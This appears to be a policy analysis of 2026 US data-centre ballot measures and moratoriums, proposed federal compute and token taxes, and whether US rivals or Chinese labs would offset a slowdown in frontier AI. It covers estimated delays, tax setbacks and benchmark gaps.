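The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 41 local measures in ten states and only one victory for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra public hearings for large industrial projects. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 45 measures. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, reports that Ballotpedia's tally for the whole of 2026 had 46 of 47 decided measures going against data centres.

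Not all of the 40 or more measures were bans. Some were temporary halts, some limited energy use, and others required officials to get voters' approval before allowing a project. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the tracker that several news outlets relied on, also includes advisory questions, which are normally non-binding. The New Republic found at least six places that voted specifically to ban construction.

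When a ban was on the ballot, voters tended to approve it by wide margins. Ohio had 20 of the measures, and two of its cities, Urbana and Hubbard, approved outright bans with 76 and 77 percent of the vote. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. It still allows large sites whose cooling systems use little water.

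### What people told pollsters

Most Americans don't want a data centre near them. Gallup found that 70 percent opposed construction in their area, according to Ground News' *Data Center Backlash Blocked $130B in US Projects During Q1 2026*, and an August survey published by the news site Heatmap found that 75 percent opposed data centres in their own communities. Opposition seems to have grown since late 2025, when an Ipsos survey found nearly half opposed, though differences in wording could explain some of the change.

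People can oppose a nearby data centre without wanting all construction to stop. DHM Research found that only 36 percent of Oregon voters favoured a moratorium, while nearly 75 percent opposed tax breaks to attract data centres (KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026)). Many voters might accept a data centre that paid full taxes, or one in another county.

The polls also don't show how many people want to slow AI itself. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two. Some opposition to data centres does come from concern about AI. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) lists the threat to jobs, along with power bills, land and water, among people's reasons for opposing construction.

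### Where the $198 billion comes from

Local opposition blocked or delayed about $198 billion of data-centre projects in the first half of 2026, according to a widely repeated figure. The figure is the sum of two quarterly estimates from Data Center Watch, which tracks such opposition and belongs to the firm 10a Labs. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion from January to March. Data Center Watch then counted 45 projects worth $68 billion from April to June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). For all of 2025, Data Center Watch counted 48 projects worth $156 billion.

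The figure gives a fair idea of how much trouble developers are having, but it is a poor measure of lost computing power. It combines cancelled projects with delayed ones, and it might count a project twice if the project was delayed in both quarters. The dollar values are what developers planned to spend, in some cases over many years, and a developer that gives up on one site may spend the money on another.

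Cancellations are rarer than delays, but they are increasing. Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) lists six cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. If those counts cover the same projects as Data Center Watch's, little more than 25% of the projects disrupted in that quarter were cancelled. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that developers halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment in the third quarter.

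Individual cases show how different the outcomes can be:

- **Cancelled.** Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus in Ashburn, Virginia, and planned four data-centre buildings there. After residents objected, it agreed never to build data centres on the land, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report.
- **Delayed.** A Pennsylvania township adopted a pause just before the developer NorthPoint applied for permission. NorthPoint is still pursuing the project but can't get local approval until next year.
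- **Relocated.** When Kotek stopped the sale of state land in Salem, Oregon, the developers submitted plans for private land instead.
- **Built anyway.** Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began within weeks.

Local opposition is only one cause of delay. In February the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the 140 US projects due in 2026 would be late, blaming power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as well as local opposition (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, dispute the popular claim that half of 2026 capacity would be delayed or cancelled.

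### How much capacity the limits have delayed

SemiAnalysis later checked the moratoriums against individual project records. By September it was tracking more than 400 proposed or enacted local restrictions in 17 states. Projects totalling about 21 gigawatts were in areas with a moratorium in force, but only three, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts (0.8 of it in New York), were likely to be late. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts of US capacity in 2027, more than double the 2026 figure, and says its forecast has "barely moved over the last 12 months".

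Most moratoriums stop officials from accepting new applications, so they don't affect a project that already has its permits. Some expire before a project needs its next approval. Others cover places where nobody was planning to build. SemiAnalysis found that Michigan's 45 moratoriums would stop almost no planned capacity.

This audit is better evidence about the near future than the $198 billion figure, because it follows projects to their expected opening dates. But it covers only moratoriums, not lawsuits, rezoning refusals or developers who gave up early. It also leaves out the Texas permit halt, which could matter more than all the local limits combined if Hinojosa extends it.

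The effect on later years could be larger. In *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026), the consultancy ABI Research predicts a sharp slowdown in new construction from 2027. It expects most of the 70 gigawatts already under construction to go ahead but considers another 276 gigawatts of planned capacity at risk. ABI sells advice to the suppliers it is warning, and sites at risk may still open.

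### Ways round a local limit

The simplest way round a local ban is to build in the next county or state. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, said Hochul's order would push companies to do that. The group has an interest in saying so, but the warning is plausible because a model's users seldom care which state its chips are in. Archie Hall, a journalist at The Economist who visited Michigan and Ohio, also guessed that the backlash will affect where companies build data centres more than whether they build them. Local governments also have reasons to compete for the business. Data centres pay about 39 percent of the budget of Loudoun County, where Amazon gave up its Ashburn plan.

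Developers find it harder to move projects elsewhere as more places close to data centres. Four states acted to limit them in under two months this summer, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban earlier in the year. If Texas stayed closed for long, other states would have to absorb a quarter of the national build-out, and some would probably respond with limits.

A developer can also avoid local limits without moving elsewhere. Brownsville, Texas, has a moratorium that does not cover SpaceX's planned data centre there because the city removed the land from the city limits. Google's campus in Michigan is on land already zoned for data processing. SpaceXAI has considered converting existing warehouses in Texas, according to a report by The Information that Bickerton cites.

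Developers can avoid a pause on grid connections by generating power on site. Many large operators are installing gas plants because they can get them running quickly, but pollution from those plants has become another cause of protest. Oregon and Texas now both use pollution permits to stop data centres, so a developer that avoids the grid may be more exposed to these measures than one that waits for a connection.

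### Frontier training or everyone else

The delays found so far are too small to slow frontier training noticeably. If a lab's training compute is a share *s* lower than it would have been, and its effective compute normally grows *g*-fold a year, the lab falls behind by

ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln *g* years.

The delayed 2.3 gigawatts are about 6 percent of the capacity SemiAnalysis expects in 2027. Losing the same share of their training compute would set the labs back about a week, if their effective compute grew 15- to 30-fold a year, as estimated earlier.

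A long moratorium in Texas, where a quarter of the US build-out is planned, could do more. If it stopped all of that construction, none of it moved elsewhere, and the labs' training compute fell by a quarter as a result, the labs would fall 31 to 39 days behind. That is slightly less than the six weeks by which Anthropic postponed its own training run, but the moratorium would hold back all the labs that depend on new American capacity. The effect would take a year or two to appear, since sites under construction would still open.

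Even that is probably too high, because a frontier lab can outbid other users for the chips that remain. It needs only a few very large sites for training and can put them wherever land and power are available. ABI expects large training clusters to move to remote campuses with their own power, to federal land or abroad. It also expects investment to concentrate on the biggest cloud companies and developers that can afford to generate their own power. Smaller operators that can't afford a power plant or two years of litigation have fewer choices.

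The counterargument is that a lab relying on a few sites is vulnerable. Losing one campus could set it back far more than the national averages suggest, and a gigawatt-scale project attracts more opposition than a small one. The risk could matter a good deal to a company like SpaceXAI if it concentrates its expansion in Texas. But such losses would slow the frontier as a whole only if several labs lost major sites at about the same time.

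If computing capacity ran short, customers would probably notice before researchers did. Data centres that serve a model's users often need to be near cities, where more neighbours may object. There is also little spare space to rent. Worldwide vacancy in leased data centres fell from 3.5 to 1.8 percent in a year, and North American tenants leased a record 13.5 gigawatts in the third quarter, according to the research firm DatacenterHawk, cited in InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026). Three of the world's four busiest leasing markets were in Texas, despite Abbott's pause. A lab short of chips could raise prices or limit usage before it cut research, much as OpenAI stopped taking new Pro subscribers in September.

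## Taxes on computing power

A company blocked by a local ban can build its data centre in the next county. A federal tax would apply in every county, but a company that paid it could build anywhere, so the tax would slow AI only by making chips, or the work done on them, more expensive.

Members of Congress proposed several taxes on computing power in the summer of 2026. Most of these members wanted to raise money for workers and towns that AI might harm. Hardly anyone has proposed a tax mainly to slow AI progress.

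### What each tax would fall on

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, distinguish a tax on a stock, the chips and data centres that companies own, from a tax on a flow, the output of those machines. Companies usually measure this output in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. A tax on chips is a tax on capital and discourages investment. Korinek and Lockwood prefer a tax on the tokens that consumers buy, which works like a sales tax. They would exempt business use, so the tax would apply to a consumer's use of a chatbot but not to AI used in manufacturing or research.

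A lab's own researchers are business users too. The token tax that Korinek and Lockwood consider efficient would therefore leave capability research untaxed.

Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes most of the federal plans below. The entry on investor Mark Cuban relies on CryptoNewz's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*.

| What changes | Who proposed it | Main purpose |
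|---|---|---|
| A tax of a few percent on data-centre operators' sales | Senator Ron Wyden | Help for affected workers and communities |
| A tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity | Representative Andrea Salinas | Housing, public lands, infrastructure |
| A tax on tokens or AI revenue that rises with unemployment | Representative Greg Casar | Public jobs programmes |
| A tax of under 50 cents per million tokens | Mark Cuban | Revenue and more efficient models |
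| A one-time tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares | Senator Bernie Sanders | Payments to the public |
| No immediate write-off for new data centres' equipment | Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden | An end to costly tax breaks |

Wyden's plan would most clearly tax frontier training. A tax on sales would normally miss a lab that trains models in its own data centre, because the lab sells nothing. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would therefore treat large operators as having a minimum level of sales, based on their costs plus a profit margin. The same rule would cover a site that does more than half its work for one very large customer, such as a company that spends at least $2 billion a year on data-centre services. A 3 percent tax would raise OpenAI's compute bill for 2026, roughly $50 billion, by up to $1.5 billion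 if operators passed on the whole tax.

Casar's bill would probably not tax the computing power that labs use for research. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), companies would pay tax on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. A lab does not sell the tokens its own research agents use. If the tax made customers buy less, the lab would have less money but more spare chips for research, as it would if it withheld a model.

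None of the federal bills that Leddy lists taxes training alone. Such a tax would target capabilities more directly, but its effect would depend heavily on what counts as training. A 20 percent tax on OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 would have cost it about $100 million, and $1 billion if it had covered all its research compute. Under the broader tax, inspectors would have to separate research from other work, which Dean and Larsen's auditors would also find difficult.

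The electricity tax is easier to collect but probably too small to stop a frontier lab. A site that drew a gigawatt all year would pay about $88 million under Salinas's tax, compared with the $16 billion price of the data centre in Saline, Michigan. Senator Elizabeth Warren has also proposed taxing data centres' energy to fund health care, jobs and education, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*.

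### Ending the existing tax breaks

Congress could also raise the cost of data centres by removing a tax break. Under current law, a company can deduct the full price of new equipment from its taxable profit in the first year, which is known as 100 percent bonus depreciation. Warner's bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would end this for AI data centres and make operators report their electricity and water use.

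The tax break is worth less than it sounds, because a company that loses it can still deduct the price of its chips over several years. Suppose a company buys $100 million of chips and has to spread the deduction evenly over five years instead of taking it all at once. At the 21 percent federal tax rate and an 8 percent annual discount rate, the change costs the company about $2.9 million. Ending the break is therefore roughly equivalent to a 3 percent tax on chips.

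Ending subsidies for data centres has support from opposite ends of politics. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Roll Back Federal Tax Incentives and Subsidies* calls for an end to all federal tax subsidies for them. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes, would also start with the subsidies, and predicts that "these data centers will be built without all the subsidies". If he is right, ending the subsidies would save public money without slowing AI.

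State tax breaks can also be large. Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). In June the state Senate's budget committee proposed keeping the exemption but charging a fee on the sites' diesel generators.

Any of the federal plans could pass the Senate with fewer votes than the construction freeze, because Congress can change taxes through budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority there. Trump could still veto the bill.

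### How far a tax would set AI back

A constant tax makes a lab buy less compute than it otherwise would, but it doesn't stop the lab's purchases from growing. If the tax cuts compute by 10 percent both this year and next, the lab stays 10 percent below its old trend, but its compute grows by the same factor between the two years as it would have without the tax.

The formula used earlier for delayed data centres also gives how far a cut in compute sets back the trend, if we replace the growth of effective compute with the yearly growth of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 10 percent cut sets the trend back about 0.8 months, and halving compute sets it back about 5 months. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the delays are about 1.4 and 9 months. Each delay happens once and does not grow if the tax lasts longer.

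The loss in capability would be smaller because methods keep improving. If effective compute grows 15- to 30-fold a year, a 10 percent cut in training compute delays progress by 11 to 14 days, and a 50 percent cut delays it by two and a half to three months. The 50 percent cut would therefore cause a one-time loss of about three points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Halving a lab's compute would probably take a very high tax. If the lab spent the same total on compute as before the tax, a tax of 11 percent would cut its compute by 10 percent, and a tax of 100 percent would halve it. A 3 percent tax, in the range Wyden's staff suggest, would delay AI progress by three or four days.

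Even that may be too high while chips are scarce. If buyers want more chips than factories can make, a modest tax might only reduce the seller's profit, and labs would get as many chips as before.

A tax could slow the rate of growth only if the tax rate kept rising. On the same assumption about purchases, cutting growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year would require the taxed price to double every year relative to the untaxed price. That means a tax of 100 percent after one year, 300 percent after two and 700 percent after three. By then the lab would be more than 15 months behind its old trend in compute. Labs that expected the increases would have good reason to buy chips early, unless the tax applied to using chips rather than buying them.

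A tax fixed in cents can rise in this way by accident, without any change in the law. Cuban's tax of 50 cents per million tokens would add 10 percent to the price of a model that costs $5 per million. If better methods cut that price to 50 cents, the same tax would double it, though this would mainly affect customers.

The rule about constant taxes has an important exception. Korinek and Lockwood imagine a later economy in which AI systems run companies and reinvest most of what they earn. An annual tax on the systems' capital would leave them less to reinvest, slowing their growth every year. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. If the systems' capital would otherwise grow 20 percent a year, a 4 percent tax would reduce that to about 15 percent (1.2 × 0.96 = 1.152). Today's labs get much of their money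 from investors, so the effect on them would probably be weaker.

### Revenue or delay

A tax on computing power raises money only if that power stays in use. Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, on the Tax Policy Center's site, that this puts the two aims of an AI tax, raising money and slowing AI, in conflict. A tax that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI, because greatly reducing the use of AI would leave little to tax.

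Suppose Congress puts a 20 percent tax on compute for which labs would otherwise have paid $100 billion. The result depends on how strongly the labs react:

| Fall in compute | Revenue | Setback if compute grows fivefold a year | Setback if it grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $18 billion | 0.8 months | 1.4 months |
| 50% | $10 billion | 5 months | 9 months |
| 90% | $2 billion | 17 months | 30 months |

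Using a compute tax to slow AI conflicts with using it to raise money, but growth in spending reduces the conflict. If spending on compute triples every year and a tax halves it, spending returns to its old level in under eight months, and the tax then raises more each year. A government could therefore delay AI by a few months and still raise a good deal of money later, but not if the tax rose fast enough to stop growth.

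I think the political side of this conflict matters more. Once a compute tax pays for jobs or health care, the people who depend on that money lose out if AI slows down. Loudoun County already depends on data centres in this way. Sanders's plan would give the public an even stronger interest in growth, because it would own half of the largest AI companies. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) cites estimates that the plan's fund would start at around $7 trillion and pay every American about $1,000 in the first year. But public ownership, unlike a compute tax, would also give the government a say in how the companies are run, which it could use to delay a training run.

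Casar and Sanders both want to slow AI, but through a different bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The clearest support for using a tax to slow AI comes from Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, who called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". He was talking about machines replacing workers, so offices could adopt AI more slowly while labs kept training new models at the same pace.

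### What economists object to

Most economists who have written about a compute tax dislike it. The main reason is a result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees from 1971, which implies that governments should usually tax what people consume and not what companies use to make other things. Compute goes into drug discovery, weather forecasts and fraud detection, so a tax on it would raise the cost of all of them. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, compare it to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the company had no input into the article.)

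Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, adds that workers could end up paying. If investors can easily put their money elsewhere, a tax on machines leads them to build fewer, so workers produce less and earn lower wages. He also doubts that anyone can define taxable compute. A chip that trains a language model can also render a video game, and companies would relabel their work to avoid the tax.

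Tokens are no easier to define. Each company decides how to divide text into tokens, as Wamhoff and colleagues point out, so the same question can produce different counts at different companies. A company could also change its method to reduce its tax. Casar's bill partly avoids this problem by also taking revenue into account. Size limits would help with compute, since a frontier lab's gigawatt data centre is easy to tell apart from a gaming computer.

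A tax on computing power could seriously harm productivity. The Congressional Budget Office expects US labour productivity to grow by 1.4 percent a year from 2025 to 2035, whereas it often grew by more than 3 percent in the 1960s. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that the country needs AI to close that gap and that a tax would discourage small firms most. ITIF also expects the tax to push investment abroad, and the Tax Foundation worries that ending the write-off for data centres could do the same.

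Moving data centres abroad is expensive, so avoiding a 3 percent tax probably wouldn't justify it. Avoiding a 100 percent tax would, and slowing AI by even a few months would take a tax that large. Congress could tax foreign data centres on what they sell to Americans, but this wouldn't apply to training runs, which have no customers. Wyden's staff left open how to treat foreign sites.

The best reply to the economists is that a tax can correct a harm that companies impose on others. A factory that pays nothing for its smoke produces too much of it, and a tax equal to the damage makes the owner take that damage into account. Korinek and Lockwood accept this principle, but they explain in a footnote to their working paper that they set aside harms from AI development, including existential risk, to concentrate on raising revenue. Their case against a compute tax therefore doesn't settle whether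 one would be justified to reduce those harms.

Albrecht accepts the principle too, but he thinks the benefits of compute to others may outweigh its harms, in which case the government should subsidise it. He points out that other companies learn from each generation of chips and models without paying for it. But when the harm is a small chance of catastrophe, this spillover can make things worse, because it also helps other labs build dangerous models sooner.

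### Whether catastrophic risk suits a tax

Taxes on harm work well when many people each do a little damage and the damage grows steadily with the amount of the taxed activity. Electricity demand is a good example, because every data centre adds to the load on the grid and a tax on the power it uses can reflect that added load reasonably well.

The risk from frontier AI comes from a handful of companies. A hospital and a frontier lab would pay the same tax on each chip, but only the lab might train a model more dangerous than any before it. Even among labs, the first to reach a new level of capability adds more risk than the fifth. A tax could exempt everyone behind the frontier, but with only about five labs left to tax, a government could simply regulate them instead.

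Setting the right rate would be close to impossible. If a training run had a one in 10,000 chance of killing all 8.2 billion people, the expected loss would be 820,000 lives. At $1 million a life, which is far below the figure US regulators use, a tax equal to that loss would be $820 billion, more than any lab could pay. If the chance were one in a billion, the tax would be about $8 million. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by at least that factor of 100,000, so the correct tax could be anything from a trivial fee to an effective ban.

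Even if the government chose the right target for compute, a tax could miss it. Suppose it wants to halve the labs' compute and imposes a 100 percent tax. If labs respond half as strongly as assumed earlier, compute falls by only 29 percent. If they respond twice as strongly, it falls by 75 percent. The tax would therefore set the trend in compute back by anywhere from under 3 to over 10 months. A limit fixes the amount of compute but leaves the cost uncertain, so it is the better choice if too much compute could be catastrophic and too little would only be expensive.

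A tax may also do little to reduce frontier labs' use of computing power, because they are competing for a very large prize and some of them, such as Anthropic, have plenty of cash. A lab that expects the winner to take most of the market will pay a high tax rather than let a rival get ahead, whereas a hospital or a start-up would cut back. The tax would then reduce the uses of AI that worry people least.

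A high tax on compute, like a limit on it, would also encourage labs to find methods that need less. Those methods tend to spread, making powerful models cheaper for everyone, including developers too small for a regulator to watch.

A limit on compute is hard to set, because compute is a poor guide to danger, and a regulator who picks the wrong number could do a lot of harm without improving safety. A tax is more flexible, because a company with a very valuable use for compute can pay it and carry on. That flexibility is useful if the aim is a modest delay or money for safety research.

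A government could get some of the benefits of both a tax and a limit by capping total compute and letting companies trade permits to use it. Hospitals and AI labs would bid against each other for permits, but the total would be certain. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* notes that an AI Futures plan for a deal between the United States and China includes such a scheme. Auctioning the permits would also raise money. The government would still need a separate rule for frontier training, since a rich lab could buy most of the permits.

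### What the lab leaders have said

Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted that AI companies or their owners might have to pay more tax. No lab leader appears to have offered a tax on compute as a way to slow progress.

In a set of policy ideas published in April, OpenAI suggested that governments rely more on revenue from capital and look at taxes related to automated labour, according to Angelo (2026) in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) aims to spread opportunity and prosperity and to build stronger institutions. Taxes on profits or capital gains would raise revenue from successful labs without making their next training runs more expensive.

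In his June essay, Amodei suggested that if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, the government could fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. He also wanted policy to buy time by slowing job losses. The economic framework his company released with the essay discusses incentives for firms to replace workers gradually. Such incentives might slow the adoption of AI, but they would not restrict the training of new models.

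Anthropic seems to have come closer to a compute tax than any other lab, with a list of ideas it gathered from economists and others. For a scenario with substantial job losses, the list included taxes on automation to offset the harm to displaced workers. A summary of the list on the blog of Eastgate Software, a vendor, mentions taxes on compute or on generating tokens. Anthropic noted that the ideas were not necessarily its own positions.

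Anthropic's later framework calls for seeking new sources of tax revenue only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, by which time the models responsible would already be in use. Casar's tax would start sooner, but its rate is tied to unemployment, so it would rise only after AI had begun to displace workers.

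## Whether rivals in the United States and China fill the gap

A compute tax passed in Washington would not apply to a lab in Beijing, and a lab that delays its own training does nothing to stop Google. Critics therefore argue that other developers will carry on, and that slowing down only changes who builds the strongest models. How much such measures would slow overall progress depends on how close the competitors are and how well they can advance without a leader to follow.

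### The American releases of autumn 2026

The table lists the main American releases from September to November and their scores on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, a set of tests run by the ranking company Artificial Analysis. The scores come from Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) and Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*.

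| Date in 2026 | Company | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 49 |
| September 3 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| September 22 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| Around October 1 | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | – |
| October | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59, later 60 |
| By late October | Meta | Muse Wonder | 50 |
| By late October | SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | – |
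| November 9 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| November 17 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| November 18 | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 |

Google did the most to fill the gap. It released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, although Hassabis had endorsed a slower pace in September. Google wrote that Gemini 4 Carbon "illustrates the pace at which we're pushing the frontier forward", as quoted in Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*. Google took precautions against misuse and gave Carbon first to companies that defend against hackers. Like Anthropic's spring delay, these steps restricted customers but not research.

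If Anthropic had held back Fable 5.2, the best available score would have stayed at 60 for eight days, until OpenAI raised it to 62. Customers would have had a slightly weaker model, but Anthropic would have lost the lead.

Between September 2024 and early August 2026, OpenAI set ten of the 13 records on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A rival matched each one 42 to 216 days later, with a median of 108 days. So if OpenAI had shut down in 2024 and everyone else had released the same models on the same dates, the public would typically have waited about three and a half months longer for those levels of capability. The true delay would probably have been longer, because rivals learn from OpenAI's models and hurry to match them.

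Prices are the best public evidence of competition for customers. By mid-November Google was selling Carbon for a promotional $2 per million input tokens. Anthropic cut Fable's price from $10 to $8, according to Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, and eight days later OpenAI cut Astra's price by 20 percent, also to $8. Both companies may have feared losing business, but the cuts don't show that customers had left because of the pauses. In September OpenAI had so much demand that it turned new Pro subscribers away. Daily usage figures wouldn't settle the question, because usage often jumps for a few days after a popular launch.

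### Whether the frontier slowed

The frontier was slightly above its trend in early September. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 on its index that month. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, so growth of 14 to 15 points a year would have taken the best score to 165 or 166 by Astra's release. That trend is already fast, since progress on the index sped up by about 90 percent in April 2024, according to Epoch AI.

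Astra's score is weak evidence about the effect of the pauses, because OpenAI had done at least part of the model's training before they began. Later scores from Artificial Analysis are more useful, and they show no slowdown. The best score on version 5 rose from 57 to 65 in the 67 days between the releases of Astra and Fable 5.2. On November 17 OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored about the same as September's Astra at roughly a sixth of the cost per task.

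Version 5 is too new to show a trend, and scores from different versions are not comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a score of 66 on September 1, but by late October the model's score had fallen to 49 because Artificial Analysis had made its tests harder.

The autumn scores would probably look much the same even if the pauses had slowed OpenAI a little. A complete 25-day halt would have lowered its score on Epoch's index by about one point, while the 90 percent interval for a single model, Claude Fable 5, spans 6.5 points (159.3 to 165.8). Anthropic's postponed training run can't have affected any model released in the autumn, and any visible slowdown from it will appear in 2027.

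Other evidence suggests faster progress. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 47 days after it restarted reinforcement learning. It was the first public model that OpenAI rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development (InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026)). According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months in its November assessment of Anthropic. METR added that it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times.

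### How far behind China is

Published estimates of the American lead range from about four months to a year, partly because they compare different things.

| Source | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 6 to 12 months | The two countries' AI capabilities overall |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Public models from each country |
| Epoch AI, open models | About 4 months | Models anyone can download, against the best of any kind |
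| AISI | 4 to 7 months | Cyber tasks only |

Amodei runs a frontier lab, so he knows of American models that the public can't use. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for fifteen weeks before the public got a comparable model, and a comparison of public models misses a lead like that. American companies release open models too, so the estimate for open models isn't strictly about China. AISI's figure could be right for hacking but wrong for scientific research.

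Epoch AI's country comparison found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, but its data stop at the end of 2025. Epoch's newer scores can extend the comparison by showing when an American model first reached the level of each Chinese record.

| Chinese model | Release | Score | First American model at that level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 27, 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | 5.7 months |
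| GLM-5.1 | April 7 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | 4.6 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 19 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 11, 2025 | 5.2 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 5, 2026 | 4.4 months |

By this count China was about five months behind in 2026, somewhat closer than its earlier average. Any single figure is uncertain, and the 90 percent interval for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, implies a gap of three to seven months.

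The gap also depends on when it is measured. In July Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind the best American model, or about four and a half months of progress at the usual rate. Seven weeks later Astra extended the American lead over Kimi K3 to almost ten points, or more than eight months. Amodei's range and Epoch's shorter one could therefore both have been right that summer.

How far China lags also depends on the test. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its test in October, the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. The newspaper attributes the drop to a large share of secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, which suit expensive American models. A lab can't train on secret questions, so the older tests may have overstated the Chinese models' ability. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Google's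 Carbon on knowledge work, and Tom's Hardware notes that low-priced Chinese open models lead one popular ranking. China is further behind on the hardest tasks than on the everyday work most customers pay for.

### Chips, power and buildings

The United States has far more computing power than China. It has 72 percent of the AI compute installed worldwide since 2022, against about 10 percent for China, according to an opinion piece on Freedom Bunker (2026). The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, so local opposition to data centres had not yet reduced it. The piece is an argument against moratoriums and gives no source for these shares, so they are only a rough guide.

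China builds data centres faster than the United States. According to the same piece, a 100-megawatt data centre takes less than 12 months to build in China, about 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. China also added a record 430 gigawatts of wind and solar power in 2025, along with 78 gigawatts of coal. Electricity is therefore a much smaller obstacle for Chinese developers than for those in the United States, where connecting a new power source to the grid can take about five years.

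China is short of advanced chips because the United States restricts sales of the best AI chips to Chinese buyers and Chinese manufacturers can't yet make enough good ones. A data centre can't train models without chips, however much power it has, so China's fast construction has not closed the gap.

Freedom Bunker replies that how fast a country adds compute matters more than how much it already has. China's industry ministry reports that the country's "intelligent computing" capacity grew by 146 percent in a year, to 2.46 times its earlier level. If American compute stopped growing and China's kept growing at that rate, China would need to multiply its compute by 72/10, or 7.2, to catch up. That would take ln 7.2 / ln 2.46, or about 2.2 years, though a chip shortage could make it longer.

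The piece's other figures also make China's expansion look less dramatic. In its forecast, Chinese data-centre capacity of all kinds grows from 32 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 40 a year later, and to more than 60 by 2030. ABI counts 70 gigawatts already under construction in the United States. If the two figures cover similar sites, the United States is now building more capacity than China is forecast to have in total by 2030.

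### Whether slowing down hands China the lead

The case against an American slowdown is strongest if AI determines military power. AI already improves targeting, logistics, electronic warfare and intelligence analysis, so a narrower lead could make it harder for the United States to deter a war. Countries that can't buy computing power from the United States might also buy it from China and adopt Chinese standards with it. Amodei shares part of this worry.

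He answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back (Mowshowitz agrees on both points). This is convincing for short delays. If every American lab stopped for six weeks, that would use up about a third of the 4.4-month gap between Kimi K3 and its American equivalent.

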